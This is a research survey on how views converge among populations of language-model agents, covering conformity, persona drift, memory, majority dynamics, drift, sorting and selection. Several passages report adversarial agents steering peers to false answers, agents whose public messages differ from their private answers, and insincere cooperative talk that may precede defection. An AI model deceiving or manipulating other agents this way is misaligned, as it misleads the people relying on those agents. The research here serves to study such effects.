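Researchers can look for three signs that an agent holds a view. The agent states the same view in private, still states it after researchers remove the other agents and their messages, and later acts on it, for instance by making the first cooperative move toward a stranger who took no part in the discussion. A matching private answer doesn't guarantee the other two signs, because a private question usually leaves the discussion in the prompt.

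### What agents answer in private

Huang and colleagues, who showed how far private and public answers can differ in discussions with adversarial agents, used six models and questions from three sets of factual trivia. A judging model labelled each private answer as true, false, mixed or uncertain. It also recorded whether the agent's public message endorsed, rejected, hedged on or ignored the adversarial agents' false claim. In a check, a judge from a different model family matched 87.5% of the private labels.

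Without adversaries, only 0.6% of the ordinary agents ended with the false answer in private. One adversary among the ten agents raised this to 44.8%, and three raised it to 60.5%. With three adversaries, agents whose private answer was false endorsed the false claim in only 34.3% of their messages. They ignored it in 36.6%, hedged in 21.2% and rejected it in 7.4%. Agents whose private answer was still true endorsed the claim in 2.3% of their messages. An endorsement therefore usually indicated a false private answer, but agents that ignored the claim could not be assumed to hold the true answer.

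The private question asked agents to draw on both their knowledge and the discussion, so an agent might have been summarising the group's view. To check this, Huang and colleagues used the saved transcripts to ask the same agents for their own answer. The agents kept 86.4% of their false answers and returned to the true answer in 9.1% of cases. Hiding which earlier messages were the agent's own hardly changed the result. In 13.7% of cases, an agent reported that the group had settled on the false answer but gave the true one as its own, so the models could tell the two questions apart.

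This is good evidence that the agents did more than report the group's opinion. But the adversaries' messages were still in the prompt each time, and a model that treats repeated assertion as evidence would give the same answers. The experiment does not show how the agents would have answered after those messages were removed.

Most earlier research that separated public from private answers found the opposite pattern, in which agents go along with the group in public but keep their own view in private. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) looked for an extreme form, pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately reject a norm but follow it because each thinks the others accept it. Social psychologists have documented pluralistic ignorance among students who overestimated how comfortable their peers were with heavy drinking.

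YS had groups of 20 agents discuss a policy, such as phasing out petrol-powered leaf blowers in a neighbourhood. The instructions gave 16 agents reasons to oppose the policy and four agents reasons to support it. They also told the opponents that the others seemed to be in favour and that they should try to fit in. Across 100 such scenarios, the share of opponents that did not voice opposition ranged from 64% for GPT-4o mini to 94% for Kimi-K2.7, with six other models in between.

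To test whether agents kept quiet only because their instructions told them to fit in, YS repeated the experiment without the lines about group opinion and fitting in. The share of agents that went along still ranged from 52% to 92%, and YS concludes that conformity arises from the interaction. That conclusion may be too strong, because the standard instructions also describe who has endorsed the policy, and YS had asked the model that wrote most of the scenarios to make dissent "socially costly".

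There is also less evidence of ignorance than of conformity. After the discussion, YS asked agents running on three of the models to estimate how many members privately opposed the policy. The true figure was 80%, and the models' average estimates were 14 to 38 percentage points too low. But the GPT-4o mini agents' average estimate was 66%, still a clear majority. On average, these agents did not think they were in the minority, so something else must have kept many of them from speaking up.

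YS and Huang and colleagues reach opposite results partly because they score neutral remarks differently. YS counts an opponent as conforming unless its statement is scored as opposition, so "There are several things to weigh up here" counts as conformity. Huang and colleagues count such a remark as not endorsing the claim. In their study, agents that still gave the true answer in private endorsed the false claim in only 2.3% of their messages, but under YS's rule 38.1% would have counted as conforming.

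The private views also came from different sources. YS wrote them into the agents' instructions, which stayed in place throughout, and asked about them only before the discussion. The answers confirm that the models could repeat their instructions, but not that the agents would have said the same afterwards. Huang and colleagues' agents had only the model's own knowledge to weigh against the conversation. Huang and colleagues also cite research on people in which a minority tends to change private judgments more than public behaviour, while a majority does the reverse. The adversaries in their study were a minority, whereas the opponents in YS had been told that most of the group disagreed with them.

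Researchers studying cooperative worldviews therefore can't assume the direction of the gap. Agents may praise cooperation in public while under instructions to distrust others, or they may absorb a cynical outlook and keep making polite, noncommittal remarks.

Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked at the model's internal activity instead of asking for a private answer. They used questions with an unstated middle step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família is located, a model has to identify Spain before it can answer "Madrid". After the agent answered correctly, scripted peers all gave a wrong answer, such as "Rome". As the agent began its second answer, Ni and Zou converted the activity in the model's layers into a ranked list of words and checked whether the middle step, here "Spain", was in the top 100.

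In three of the four models, agents that had switched to the peers' answer still represented the original middle step more often than an unrelated one, by 85, 22 and 24 percentage points. Ni and Zou call this a represented premise, not a belief. This distinction matters because the question still mentioned the Sagrada Família, so the model could have worked out "Spain" again without leaning toward Madrid. Agents that switched also represented the middle step behind the peers' answer. When Ni and Zou artificially strengthened the original middle step, only the two Qwen models went back to their original answers. Switching does not erase the facts that support the first answer, but the presence of those facts does not show that the agent still believes it.

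### Agents that never adopted their assigned views

Experimenters often create a varied population by giving each agent a persona with its own values. If the agents ignore those values, the population may start out less varied than its personas. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) found this on a large scale in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*.

The study used 1,238 personas based on respondents to the World Values Survey, which has asked people in dozens of countries about their beliefs and attitudes. Each persona had a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values. The personas held 3,895 conversations in pairs, on 15 topics such as unemployment benefits and remote work. After each conversation, the software added a summary to the agent's memory, including the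 estimated effect on its values. The study used the same design with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B.

A judging model then inferred each agent's values from what it had written. In the first two conversations, only 44.2% of GPT-4o's personas, 44.6% of Gemini's and 32.1% of Gemma's clearly expressed the values in their instructions. Counting balanced positions as well raised these figures to 52.5%, 47.5% and 37.1%. On the stricter count, only 1.9% of personas later drifted with GPT-4o, 3.9% with Gemini and 6.4% with Gemma.

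The personas' final views look more alike than their instructions, but for Gemini most of that difference was there almost from the beginning. The instructions placed 10.3% of the personas in the corner that combines traditional and survival values. By the end, the judge placed 18.4% of GPT-4o's personas there, 37.2% of Gemini's and 39.2% of Gemma's. The share with balanced positions on both scales fell from 19.8% to between 6.6% and 13.0%. Gemini's share in the traditional-survival corner grew by about 27 percentage points, but only 3.9% of its personas drifted during the months of simulated conversation, so drift could explain at most about 4 of those points.

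Several rare combinations of values also became more common, so the final distribution was not simply narrower. The topics may have contributed to the growth of survival values, because benefits, prices and retirement are hard to discuss without mentioning economic security.

Two features of the design may exaggerate the contrast between early failure and later stability. The first two conversations contain many turns, so some agents may have started with the right values and lost them while talking with their first partner. Atif and colleagues also measured drift by comparing the first two conversations with the agent's whole history, which includes them. With about six conversations per persona, this comparison would dilute a late change. Interviewing each agent before its first conversation and after its last would avoid both problems.

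The agents' instructions caused some of the early failure. Atif and colleagues reran the simulation with 82 personas that had values but no demographic details such as age, country or religion. The share that clearly expressed their values rose to 71% for GPT-4o and 68.3% for Gemini, but only to 39% for Gemma. The odds of failure were three to five times as high when personas had a persuasive speaking style. An instruction to be persuasive may lead a model to use its standard arguments and express the persona's values less clearly. In a population of agents assigned selfish or generous values, this could make the agents sound alike before they influenced one another.

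### What remains when the peers stop talking

The most direct way to test whether a shared view persists is to remove the peers' messages. In *BOUNDARY_SYNC*, Liu (2026) did this repeatedly within a single run. Five GPT-4o agents with different personas, including an activist and a traditionalist, assessed gender stereotypes about occupations by dividing probability among several categories. In some rounds, the prompt included the agent's own previous assessment and the average of the others', with advice on how much weight to give each.

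Liu measured how far each agent's new assessment moved from its previous position, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. In one experiment, agents received peer information only every other round. The divergence averaged 0.046 in rounds with it and 0.116 in rounds without it, the latter close to the 0.12 of agents that never communicated. The divergence did not fall over time either, going from 0.096 in the first round to 0.131 in the tenth. When agents received updated peer information every round, the divergence fell from 0.438 to 0.001 in ten rounds.

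These figures describe how steady each agent was, and steady agents can still differ widely from one another. In a smaller direct comparison, Liu found that similarity between agents was above 0.97 with peer information and between 0.55 and 0.81 without it. Irrelevant text from Wikipedia did not make GPT-4o's agents steadier, so the longer prompt did not cause the effect. But the peer message also included each agent's own last assessment, and Liu did not test that part alone, so some of the effect may come from agents copying themselves. The round-by-round results also come from only ten runs per condition.

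Liu calls the influence stateless, meaning that it depends only on what is in the prompt at the time, as one would expect of a model with fixed parameters. But it would be a mistake to extend the result to agents that keep a memory, because they can record a peer's view and read it again after the peer has gone.

Jiang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-based Modeling*, found that agents of this kind recovered only partly. Each of 50 agents started with a stance on gun control or abortion, taken from a real Reddit comment and scored from −1 to 1. In the runs most relevant here, either all the agents used the language model Phi-4 or all followed a numerical rule. A Phi-4 agent's prompt contained its opening statement, its previous reasoning and memory, and its neighbours' latest messages. After each round, every agent switched to the five neighbours whose current opinions were closest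 to its original stance.

The numerical agents provide a standard of comparison. Each one chose the opinion *z* that minimised

Σ(*z* − *z*ⱼ)² + 5*ρ*(*z* − *s*)²,

where the sum covers its five neighbours' opinions *z*ⱼ, *s* is its original stance, and *ρ* is its stubbornness, between 0.3 and 0.7. The solution is a weighted average of the neighbours and the original stance. With *ρ* = 0.5, the original stance gets a third of the weight. An agent that started at 0.9 and has neighbours averaging 0 will express 0.3, and if it later finds neighbours averaging 0.6, it will move back to 0.7.

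In both populations, opinions clustered near the middle after the first exchange, with a variance of about 0.25. As the agents found more like-minded neighbours, the variance rose to 0.597 in the numerical population but only 0.304 in the Phi-4 population. The Phi-4 agents also ended much further from where they had started. The formula's second term, which penalises distance from the original stance, was 13.2 times as large for them as for the numerical population after Jiang and colleagues divided it by the lowest total cost possible on the same network.

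The agents stayed near the middle even though they saw their original statement every round. They may have kept their compromises because they had written them into memory, or because they were always exposed to neighbours who had moderated too. Some of the apparent movement may not be due to influence at all. An agent's starting score came from a Reddit user's comment, while every later score came from text by Phi-4, which may write more mildly than people on Reddit. A run in which Phi-4 agents restated their views without seeing any neighbours would have measured this effect.

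Together with Liu's results, this suggests that memory determines much of the outcome, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it. Researchers could test this by letting agents with memories reach agreement, removing the peers' messages, erasing the memories that half the agents had written, and then asking all the agents again.

### Whether it matters what agents privately think

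One could argue that private views make little difference to a population, because agents act on one another's messages and never see one another's private answers. There is good evidence that agents do act on these messages. Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Consensus*, had four copies of a model decide separately whether to approve a case, block it or send it for review. The copies then decided again after reading comments that hinted at a wrong decision without recommending it. Accuracy fell in all nine models, by between 12.7 and 47.8 percentage points. Neutral comments had much less effect on the three Gemini models, whose accuracy stayed within four points of its original level.

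The researchers had written the comments, so no agent held the view that the comments hinted at. A statement can evidently change decisions even when it doesn't express any agent's own view. Sheshanarayana and colleagues then showed each agent the others' original private decisions. Depending on the model, 62% to 100% of the agents that had abandoned a correct decision returned to it. The researchers interpret this as agents correcting a false impression of the group. But the agents could equally have been conforming again, this time to a clearer majority, because four copies of one model will often have made the same private decision.

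Statements can also affect the agent that makes them. Huang and colleagues studied agents that privately held the true answer before speaking first in a round. Of those that endorsed the false claim, 27.8% had adopted it by the end of the round, compared with 1.8% of those that rejected it. The agents that endorsed it may already have been wavering, but Ni and Zou provide experimental evidence that an agent's own words influence what it says later. They found that 8% of Qwen3.5-4B agents gave in to three unanimous peers when they could see their own earlier answer, compared with 89% when it was hidden.

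A view that agents only repeat can therefore spread, and can even be hard to dislodge. After the first two rounds of discussion, YS inserted a message openly opposing the policy. Opposition then rose by more than 30 percentage points in at most 26% of scenarios for seven of the eight models, and in 48% for GPT-4o. With Kimi-K2.7 it never rose that much, even when the message reported that 80% of the group privately opposed the policy. The agents kept supporting, or at least not opposing, a policy they had been instructed to reject.

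Whether agents hold a cooperative outlook or only repeat it matters when they change groups or have to act. If the outlook exists only in the current exchange of messages, agents will lose it when they join another group or the conversation changes topic. Agents may also praise reciprocity and then defect when points are at stake. The decisions in *Phantom Consensus* come closest to testing how agents act, but they had no consequences for the agents, who could still see the comments when deciding. If agents do act on one another's cooperative statements, insincere statements could leave the population worse off than silence would, because they would encourage trust in partners that intend to defect.

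## What causes the convergence?

Agents may come to share a view for at least five reasons. Their model may have leaned toward it from the start, or the agents may have influenced one another. Chance may have given the view an early lead that then grew. Agents with other views may have left while agents who held it joined. Or agents with that view may have been more successful, so more copies of them survived.

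Several of these explanations can apply to one population. Influence, for example, explains why agents come to agree, but which view they agree on may depend on a shared bias, the starting mix or luck. To tell the explanations apart, researchers can change one condition at a time and look for the following results.

| Explanation | What researchers should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| **Shared starting bias** | Agents that never meet give similar answers, and the end point changes when the model's training does |
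| **Social influence** | The end point depends on what other agents say, including how many held each view at the start |
| **Chance** | Runs with identical starting conditions end in different places, especially in small populations |
| **Changes in who takes part** | The population becomes more uniform, but the agents that stay throughout do not |
| **Selection** | The end point depends on which agents get copied, and differs from that of a population with random copying |

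### A shared starting bias

Copies of one model have the same training, so they may agree before they exchange any messages. A shared bias can also emerge gradually as agents pass text along a chain. In iterated learning, each learner forms a belief from examples that the previous learner produced, then produces examples for the next. Tom Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved in 2007 that, under certain assumptions, the starting point of such a chain eventually has no effect on the learners' beliefs. The beliefs instead follow the learners' common prior, meaning the probabilities they would assign without seeing any examples.

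Suppose every learner starts out 80% sure that strangers usually return favours. A learner who settles on this trusting view tells the next learner about a returned favour 70% of the time and about a betrayal 30% of the time. A learner who settles on the suspicious view does the reverse. By Bayes' rule, someone who hears about a returned favour should give the trusting view a probability of

(0.8 × 0.7) ÷ (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.90.

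After a story about a betrayal, the probability is 0.63. The learner then picks one of the two views at random, using these probabilities, and tells a story of its own.

If the first learner is suspicious, the second has a 71% chance of being trusting (0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.63). The chance rises to 79% for the third learner and 80% for the fourth and every later learner. A chain that began with a trusting learner would also settle at 80%, because the first learner's influence fades with each retelling while every new learner has the same prior.

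Learners would still not all agree. Among 100 separate chains, about 80 would have a trusting learner at any given moment, and each chain would sometimes switch. But if learners always chose the more probable view instead of picking at random, they would all become trusting, because both probabilities of the trusting view, 0.90 and 0.63, are above one half.

The proof assumes that all learners have the same prior, learn only from their predecessor, and know how often each view leads to each kind of story. It also assumes that learners can get from any view to any other, and that nobody selects which stories are passed on. Populations of language-model agents often break these conditions. Agents on different models have different priors, agents with memory can reuse old text, and experimenters may pass on only the most successful agents' advice. Language models may not follow Bayes' rule either.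 The result is most useful as a prediction for experiments without selection, in which repeated rewriting should make a text more like what the model tends to write anyway.

Researchers can test for a shared bias by changing the model's training. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, had agents discuss 12 questions on subjects from climate change to music. They separated the effect of interaction from three biases: toward the model's usual stance, toward agreeing with any statement in the prompt, and toward the stance of the agent that spoke first. The agents' opinions quickly converged on a shared attractor. When the researchers trained a model further on strongly opinionated statements, some of them false, the attractor shifted toward those opinions. This is good evidence that training can determine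 which opinions agents converge on.

Differences in training also seem to matter more than differences in assigned character. In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (Savcisens, Dies and colleagues, 2026), 48 agents in a simulation called CoevolveSim judged whether medical statements, such as that the drug terbutaline is a treatment for asthma, were correct, incorrect or neither. Over ten rounds, each agent saw a summary of its neighbours' answers and roles and then judged the same statement again. In some populations, all the agents ran on one version of Llama and differed only in their assigned roles, such as physician or mathematician. In others, they ran on 15 versions of Llama, 14 of which had further training in fields such as medicine, chemistry and cybersecurity.

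Savcisens and colleagues measured consensus as the share of agents that gave the most common answer. It rose by only 0.03 to 0.04 in populations with one model and random roles, but by 0.17 to 0.19 in populations that mixed models. Consensus could not rise in 65% of the single-model runs because all 48 agents agreed before they saw anyone else's answer. The mixed populations started at about 0.70 and, despite the larger rise, ended with less agreement than the single-model ones. Giving agents different roles therefore created little disagreement for them to resolve by influencing each other, while giving them different training created much more. All 15 models were small and related, so models from different companies might disagree even more.

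### Social influence

To study influence separately, researchers need a question on which the model has little leaning. The naming game was designed for this. Agents are paired at random, and each chooses a name. They gain points if the names match and lose points if they differ, and each then learns what the other chose. The agents know nothing about the wider population and get no reward for agreement beyond their own pair.

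Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran the game with 24 agents and ten letters as names, and gave each agent a memory of its last five interactions. They shuffled the list of letters for every agent in every interaction. Populations of all four models settled on a single letter, and those of three models did so by the fifteenth round. In further tests, populations of up to 200 agents also agreed, as did populations choosing among 26 letters.

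The agents responded strongly to their partners. If the names matched in their first interaction, agents used the same name again 99.4% of the time, and if the names didn't match, they switched 97.3% of the time. Once a name becomes common, it fills the agents' memories, and choosing it is the easiest way to score.

Some letters won far more often than others, which would not be expected if the letters were equivalent. Ashery and colleagues looked for the cause in a simpler game with only the letters Q and M. Llama 3.1 agents with empty memories chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By the third interaction they chose it 56.3% of the time, because they treated mirror-image histories differently. An agent that had played M against a partner's Q, and then Q against a partner's M, chose M next 84.8% of the time. When the letters in that history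 were swapped, an agent chose Q only 45.1% of the time.

Ashery and colleagues conclude that a population can develop a bias that its members do not have individually. That is true of members with empty memories, but the model itself still responds unevenly to history. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured this uneven response in single agents, without any interaction. They gave the agents invented memories covering all 1,365 possible histories of up to five interactions and recorded the probability of each next choice. They then used these probabilities to simulate populations, and the results closely matched those of real interacting agents.

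A shared bias can therefore be hard to detect by questioning agents before they meet. For instance, a model might be evenly split on whether to trust strangers but react more strongly to a betrayal than to a kindness. Flint and colleagues found that interaction sometimes reversed the initial preference. Individual Llama agents chose "straight" more often than "gay", but populations of six or more usually settled on "gay".

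Ashery and colleagues tested whether a committed minority could overturn an established convention. They filled every agent's memory with one letter, then added agents that always chose the other. The critical mass, or smallest committed group that converted the population, ranged from 2% to 67% depending on the model and the letter. In the 2% case, one committed agent in a population of 48 was enough to replace a letter that the model already disfavoured. One Llama 3.1 population abandoned its disfavoured letter without any committed agents. A low critical mass may therefore reflect a model's bias as much as the minority's influence.

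Agents can also follow a majority that they see directly. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, showed each agent a list of all the others with their current opinions, and then asked it to choose its own. The two opinions were arbitrary, and agents had no reward for agreeing. Let *m* be the share of agents with the first opinion minus the share with the second. For nearly all the models, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion was close to

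*P* = ½[tanh(*βm*) + 1].

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, so *P* lies between 0 and 1. The majority force, *β*, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. Suppose 60% of the group holds the first opinion, so that *m* = 0.2. With *β* = 1, an agent chooses that opinion 60% of the time, which keeps the split the same. With *β* = 3, an agent chooses it 77% of the time, so the majority grows. When the majority reaches 77%, the next agent joins it 96% of the time.

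Full agreement within a reasonable time requires the majority force, *β*, to exceed about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or roughly 2 for 50 agents. Groups of 50 GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus agents reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while groups of GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku agents never did. For most models, the majority force weakened as the group grew. Full agreement became impractical above about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. These models are now old, and the more capable among them tended to follow the majority more strongly, so current models may have higher limits.

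A majority can also lead agents to wrong answers on questions they would otherwise get right. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, describes a follow-up experiment in which models compared the lengths of lines. The models were always right when they answered alone, but they changed some of their answers when told that a group had chosen the wrong line. They conformed more to groups described as scientists or judges than to groups described as children or chatbots. A shared bias cannot explain these errors, because the models answered correctly on their own.

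On political questions, models usually have a leaning that competes with the majority. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing positions. They added the model's bias, *h*, to the earlier formula:

*P* = ½{tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)] + 1}.

The bias acts like an extra majority of size *h*. When the group is evenly split, *m* is 0 and only the bias matters. When a large majority holds the position the model is biased against, the majority and the bias push in opposite directions.

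Varying a group's starting split of opinion can separate influence from shared bias. De Marzo and colleagues started groups of 50 Gemma 3 agents with different splits between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups that started evenly split always moved to the first position. When 70% of agents started with the second, some groups moved to the first and others to the second, and when 90% did, nearly all moved to the second. On renewable energy versus fossil fuels, however, Gemma groups always ended up favouring renewables, even when a large majority started out favouring fossil fuels. Influence could therefore override the shared bias on the first question but did not on the second.

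The formula also predicts when a group can remain on the side its model disfavours. For *β* = 2, this is possible when the bias is below about 0.27. Even a model that would choose its favoured side about 74% of the time in an evenly split group falls just under that limit. The formula predicts that this can happen for more than 60% of the pairs tested with Gemma. In further simulations that started with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side, it correctly predicted for most pairs whether the group would stay there or move back.

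These agents had no memory and only named a position, so the results are about stated views. Each agent also saw the whole group's opinions at every step, which makes a majority much easier to see than it would be in a series of private conversations.

### Chance

Agents can reach agreement on an option that none of them favoured. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, calls this memetic drift, by analogy with the random changes in gene frequencies that biologists call genetic drift. In Tanaka's mathematical model, each agent has a probability for every option. A random speaker picks an option according to its own probabilities and says it. A random listener then updates its probabilities by the rule

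*x* ← (1 − *η*)*x* + *ηe*.

Here *x* is the listener's list of probabilities, and *e* is a list with 1 for the option the listener just heard and 0 for the others. The adaptation rate, *η*, is between 0 and 1 and determines how much one message changes *x*.

Suppose ten agents each choose "cat" or "dog" with probability 0.5, and *η* is 0.2. One speaker happens to say "cat". The listener's probability for "cat" rises to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6. If it hears "cat" again, the probability rises to 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.68. If it then hears "dog", the probability falls to 0.8 × 0.68 = 0.544.

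After the first message, the listener says "cat" 60% of the time when it speaks, so the next agent is slightly more likely to hear "cat". The original speaker was undecided, but it could only say one word, and the listener treated that word as evidence. If the speaker had reported its exact probabilities, the listener would have stayed at 0.5 and the group would have remained undecided. With single words, the group's preference shifts at random until one option dominates. Messages then vary less, so the group tends to keep that preference.

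The wandering is slower in larger populations. A message that moves one listener by 0.1 moves the average of ten agents by 0.01, but the average of 100 agents by only 0.001. Tanaka measures how far a group has moved toward agreement by squaring the average probabilities and adding them up. The total is 0.5 for the undecided group and 1 at full agreement, and the first message raises it to 0.51² + 0.49² = 0.5002. For an undecided group in general, the average increase per message is

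*η*²(1 − 1/*K*) ÷ (*mN*²),

where *K* is the number of options, *N* is the number of agents, and *m* is the communication bandwidth, which here means the number of options the speaker draws for each message.

Doubling the population therefore cuts the increase per message to a quarter, so consensus takes about four times as many messages, or twice as many per agent. Higher bandwidth also weakens drift, because several draws reflect the speaker's probabilities more accurately than one. A speaker that makes four draws per message produces a quarter of the drift.

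Tanaka tested these predictions with GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, which named an object using made-up labels and received no rewards. In both models, early movement toward agreement fell roughly as 1/*N*², and the number of messages needed for consensus grew roughly as *N*². GPT-4o agents also showed the predicted effect of bandwidth. The message counts came only from runs that reached agreement, so they may be too low for any population size at which some runs failed.

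A slight bias can matter a great deal in a large group. With two options, the model gives the favoured one a chance of winning of about

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*Γ*)), where *Γ* = *mNh*/*η*.

The bias *h* makes speakers say the favoured word more often than they would from their probabilities alone. With *h* = 0.01, an undecided speaker says it 50.25% of the time instead of 50%. If *η* is 0.2 and speakers say one word at a time, the favoured word wins about 60% of the time among eight agents, over 99% of the time among 100, and almost always among 800. In Tanaka's experiments with GPT-4o, the winner varied from run to run among eight agents, but "cat" consistently beat "dog" among 800.

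Flint and colleagues found the same tendency in the naming game, where agents remember several interactions and can respond to them unevenly. When simulated GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", populations of 3, 10, 100 and 1,000 settled on "African" in 59.9%, 72.0%, 98.1% and virtually 100% of runs, respectively. The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents for one model and word pair to about 10,000 for another.

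Even if 1,000 runs all end in the same convention, a second convention may also be stable. In their equations for very large populations, Flint and colleagues found that agreement on either word was often an attractor. All the runs began with empty memories, so a large population always started in the same basin of attraction. A few chance matches could move a small population into the other basin.

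Models are probably less neutral about most worldviews than about made-up labels, so chance probably matters less. Suppose a model's bias made an undecided agent express a trusting view 52.5% of the time. With *η* = 0.2, Tanaka's formula gives the trusting view a 99% chance of winning even among ten agents. Chance matters more when agents adapt more strongly. If they adopted whatever they had just heard (*η* = 1), the trusting view would have a 73% chance of winning. Ashery and colleagues' agents, which nearly always switched after a mismatch, began close to this extreme.

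Many experiments also have too few runs to tell whether the outcome was due to chance. If two worldviews were equally likely to win, three runs would all converge on the same one a quarter of the time.

### Changes in who takes part

A group can become more uniform even if none of its members change their views. If three of the five suspicious agents in a group of ten leave and three trusting agents replace them, the trusting share rises from 50% to 80%. Researchers who looked only at the group's average could easily mistake this for persuasion.

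*Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han et al., 2026) looked for this effect in 42 topical communities on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, over 100 days. It used text embeddings to measure the average similarity between posts in each community each week. Similarity rose significantly in 12 communities and fell significantly in eight, while posts across all the communities became more varied overall. There was therefore no general convergence to explain, although writing in some communities became more uniform.

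Li and colleagues then considered only agents that had been active in at least 10 of the 18 weeks studied. If agents were adapting to their communities, these long-standing members should have shown it most clearly. But in most of the 31 communities with enough of them, their posts became either no more similar or less similar. None of the communities that had become more uniform overall showed a significant increase in similarity among long-standing members. These tests included fewer agents and so could have missed small changes, but they provide little evidence that agents gradually adapted.

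Newcomers, however, seemed to fit in from the start. Their first posts had an average similarity of 0.47 to the typical post in the community they joined, compared with 0.34 for another community chosen at random. Among agents with at least three posts, those that wrote more like their community stayed active slightly longer, for an average of 3.69 weeks compared with 3.40. Li and colleagues conclude that communities attract agents that already write in a compatible way and keep them longer.

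The evidence for attraction is weaker than it appears. An agent's first post in a forum about cryptocurrency will resemble other posts there simply because it is about cryptocurrency. Li and colleagues tried to account for this with the agents' public profiles, which explained only 5.6% of the variation in newcomers' similarity. But a profile may reveal little about an agent's interests, and the instructions that determine what it writes are private. The newcomer may also have read the forum before posting, in which case its similarity could result from influence.

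Communities with higher turnover became uniform more slowly. This is also hard to reconcile with a simple version of the sorting explanation, because more arrivals and departures should give sorting more opportunities. Li and colleagues suggest that newcomers may need an established core of members to sort around. A departure may also reflect an owner's decision rather than the agent's.

The study is about language, but researchers could use the same comparison for worldviews. They would record each agent's stance when it joined, track the agents that stayed, and calculate how much of the population's change came from arrivals and departures.

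### Selection

When successful agents leave more copies, a population can change without its members talking to one another. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with 20 agents that solved arithmetic problems over 25 rounds. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their standing instructions, or system prompts. They had no memory and never saw one another's answers. They also didn't know the rules of the market or how well they were doing, so they could not plan for either.

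Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the other, accuracy didn't affect earnings, and each token of output (a word or part of a word) cost 1 unit. An agent that ran out of money left the market. To replace it, the software picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation".

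Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times. In the market that penalised mistakes, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the market that charged for tokens, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, and average output fell from 309 tokens to 160. The populations started from the same prompt and faced the same problems, so the different rules probably caused the opposite outcomes.

However, the model that rewrites the prompts can introduce a mutation bias. Even if every agent were equally successful, the rewriting might keep pushing the prompts in one direction, as in iterated learning. To test this, Pilgrim and colleagues ran a neutral condition with no payments. Each round, the software removed two agents at random and rewrote the prompts of others chosen at random. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, the increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple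 tests, and the researchers say only that they cannot rule out a mutation bias.

If the increase is real, about half of the 57-point improvement in the first market could have happened without selection. Selection probably contributed, because final accuracy was significantly higher in that market than in the neutral condition. The evidence for selection is stronger in the market that charged for tokens, because accuracy fell there even though any mutation bias would have pushed it up. Without the neutral condition, all of the improvement in the first market would have seemed to come from selection. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that earlier work on the donor game, in which agents pass advice to their successors, had no such control.

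The agents' ancestry shows how selection can make a population uniform. In the neutral condition, an average of 6.7 of the 20 original agents still had descendants in the last round, and the other lines had died out by chance. In the market that charged for tokens, which replaced agents at almost the same rate, the average was only 1.3. All the surviving agents descended from a single original agent in eight of that market's ten runs, and in none of the neutral runs.

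Accuracy fell in that market because agents that wrote less also made more mistakes, even though nothing rewarded wrong answers. They probably made more mistakes because they did less of their working in writing. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and output was 0.82. A worldview could spread or disappear in the same way if it went with a trait that selection favoured or penalised. For example, if cooperative agents tended to write longer messages, a charge for tokens could make a population less cooperative even if its designers only wanted to save money.

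## Does cooperation grow when agents advise their successors?

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) explained to their agents the rules of a game in which generosity makes the whole group richer. They also told the agents that only the better-scoring half would survive, whereas the agents in the market experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues did not know what they were competing for. Newcomers could read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. No two agents met twice, so an agent that gave something away could only get a return from someone else.

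### Helping those who help others

Indirect reciprocity means helping someone because of how they have treated others. If Ana helps Ben, Carla may hear about it and later help Ana. Under direct reciprocity, such as tit-for-tat, Ben would have to return the favour himself.

Theorists usually study indirect reciprocity with a donation game, in which a donor can either give up an amount *c* so that a recipient gains a larger amount *b*, or do nothing. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) explains that this game removes direct reciprocity and leaves only the question of how an observer should judge the donor. It also shows that the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if two players decide simultaneously whether to help each other. If *c* is 1 and *b* is 2, each player gains 1 when both help, but a player who receives help without giving any gains 2.

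The simplest kind of reputation is an image score, which rises when an agent helps and falls when it refuses. Helping only those with a good enough score is stable against free riders if

*qb* > *c*,

where *q* is the probability that the donor knows the recipient's score. If the benefit is twice the cost, donors need to know the score more than half the time.

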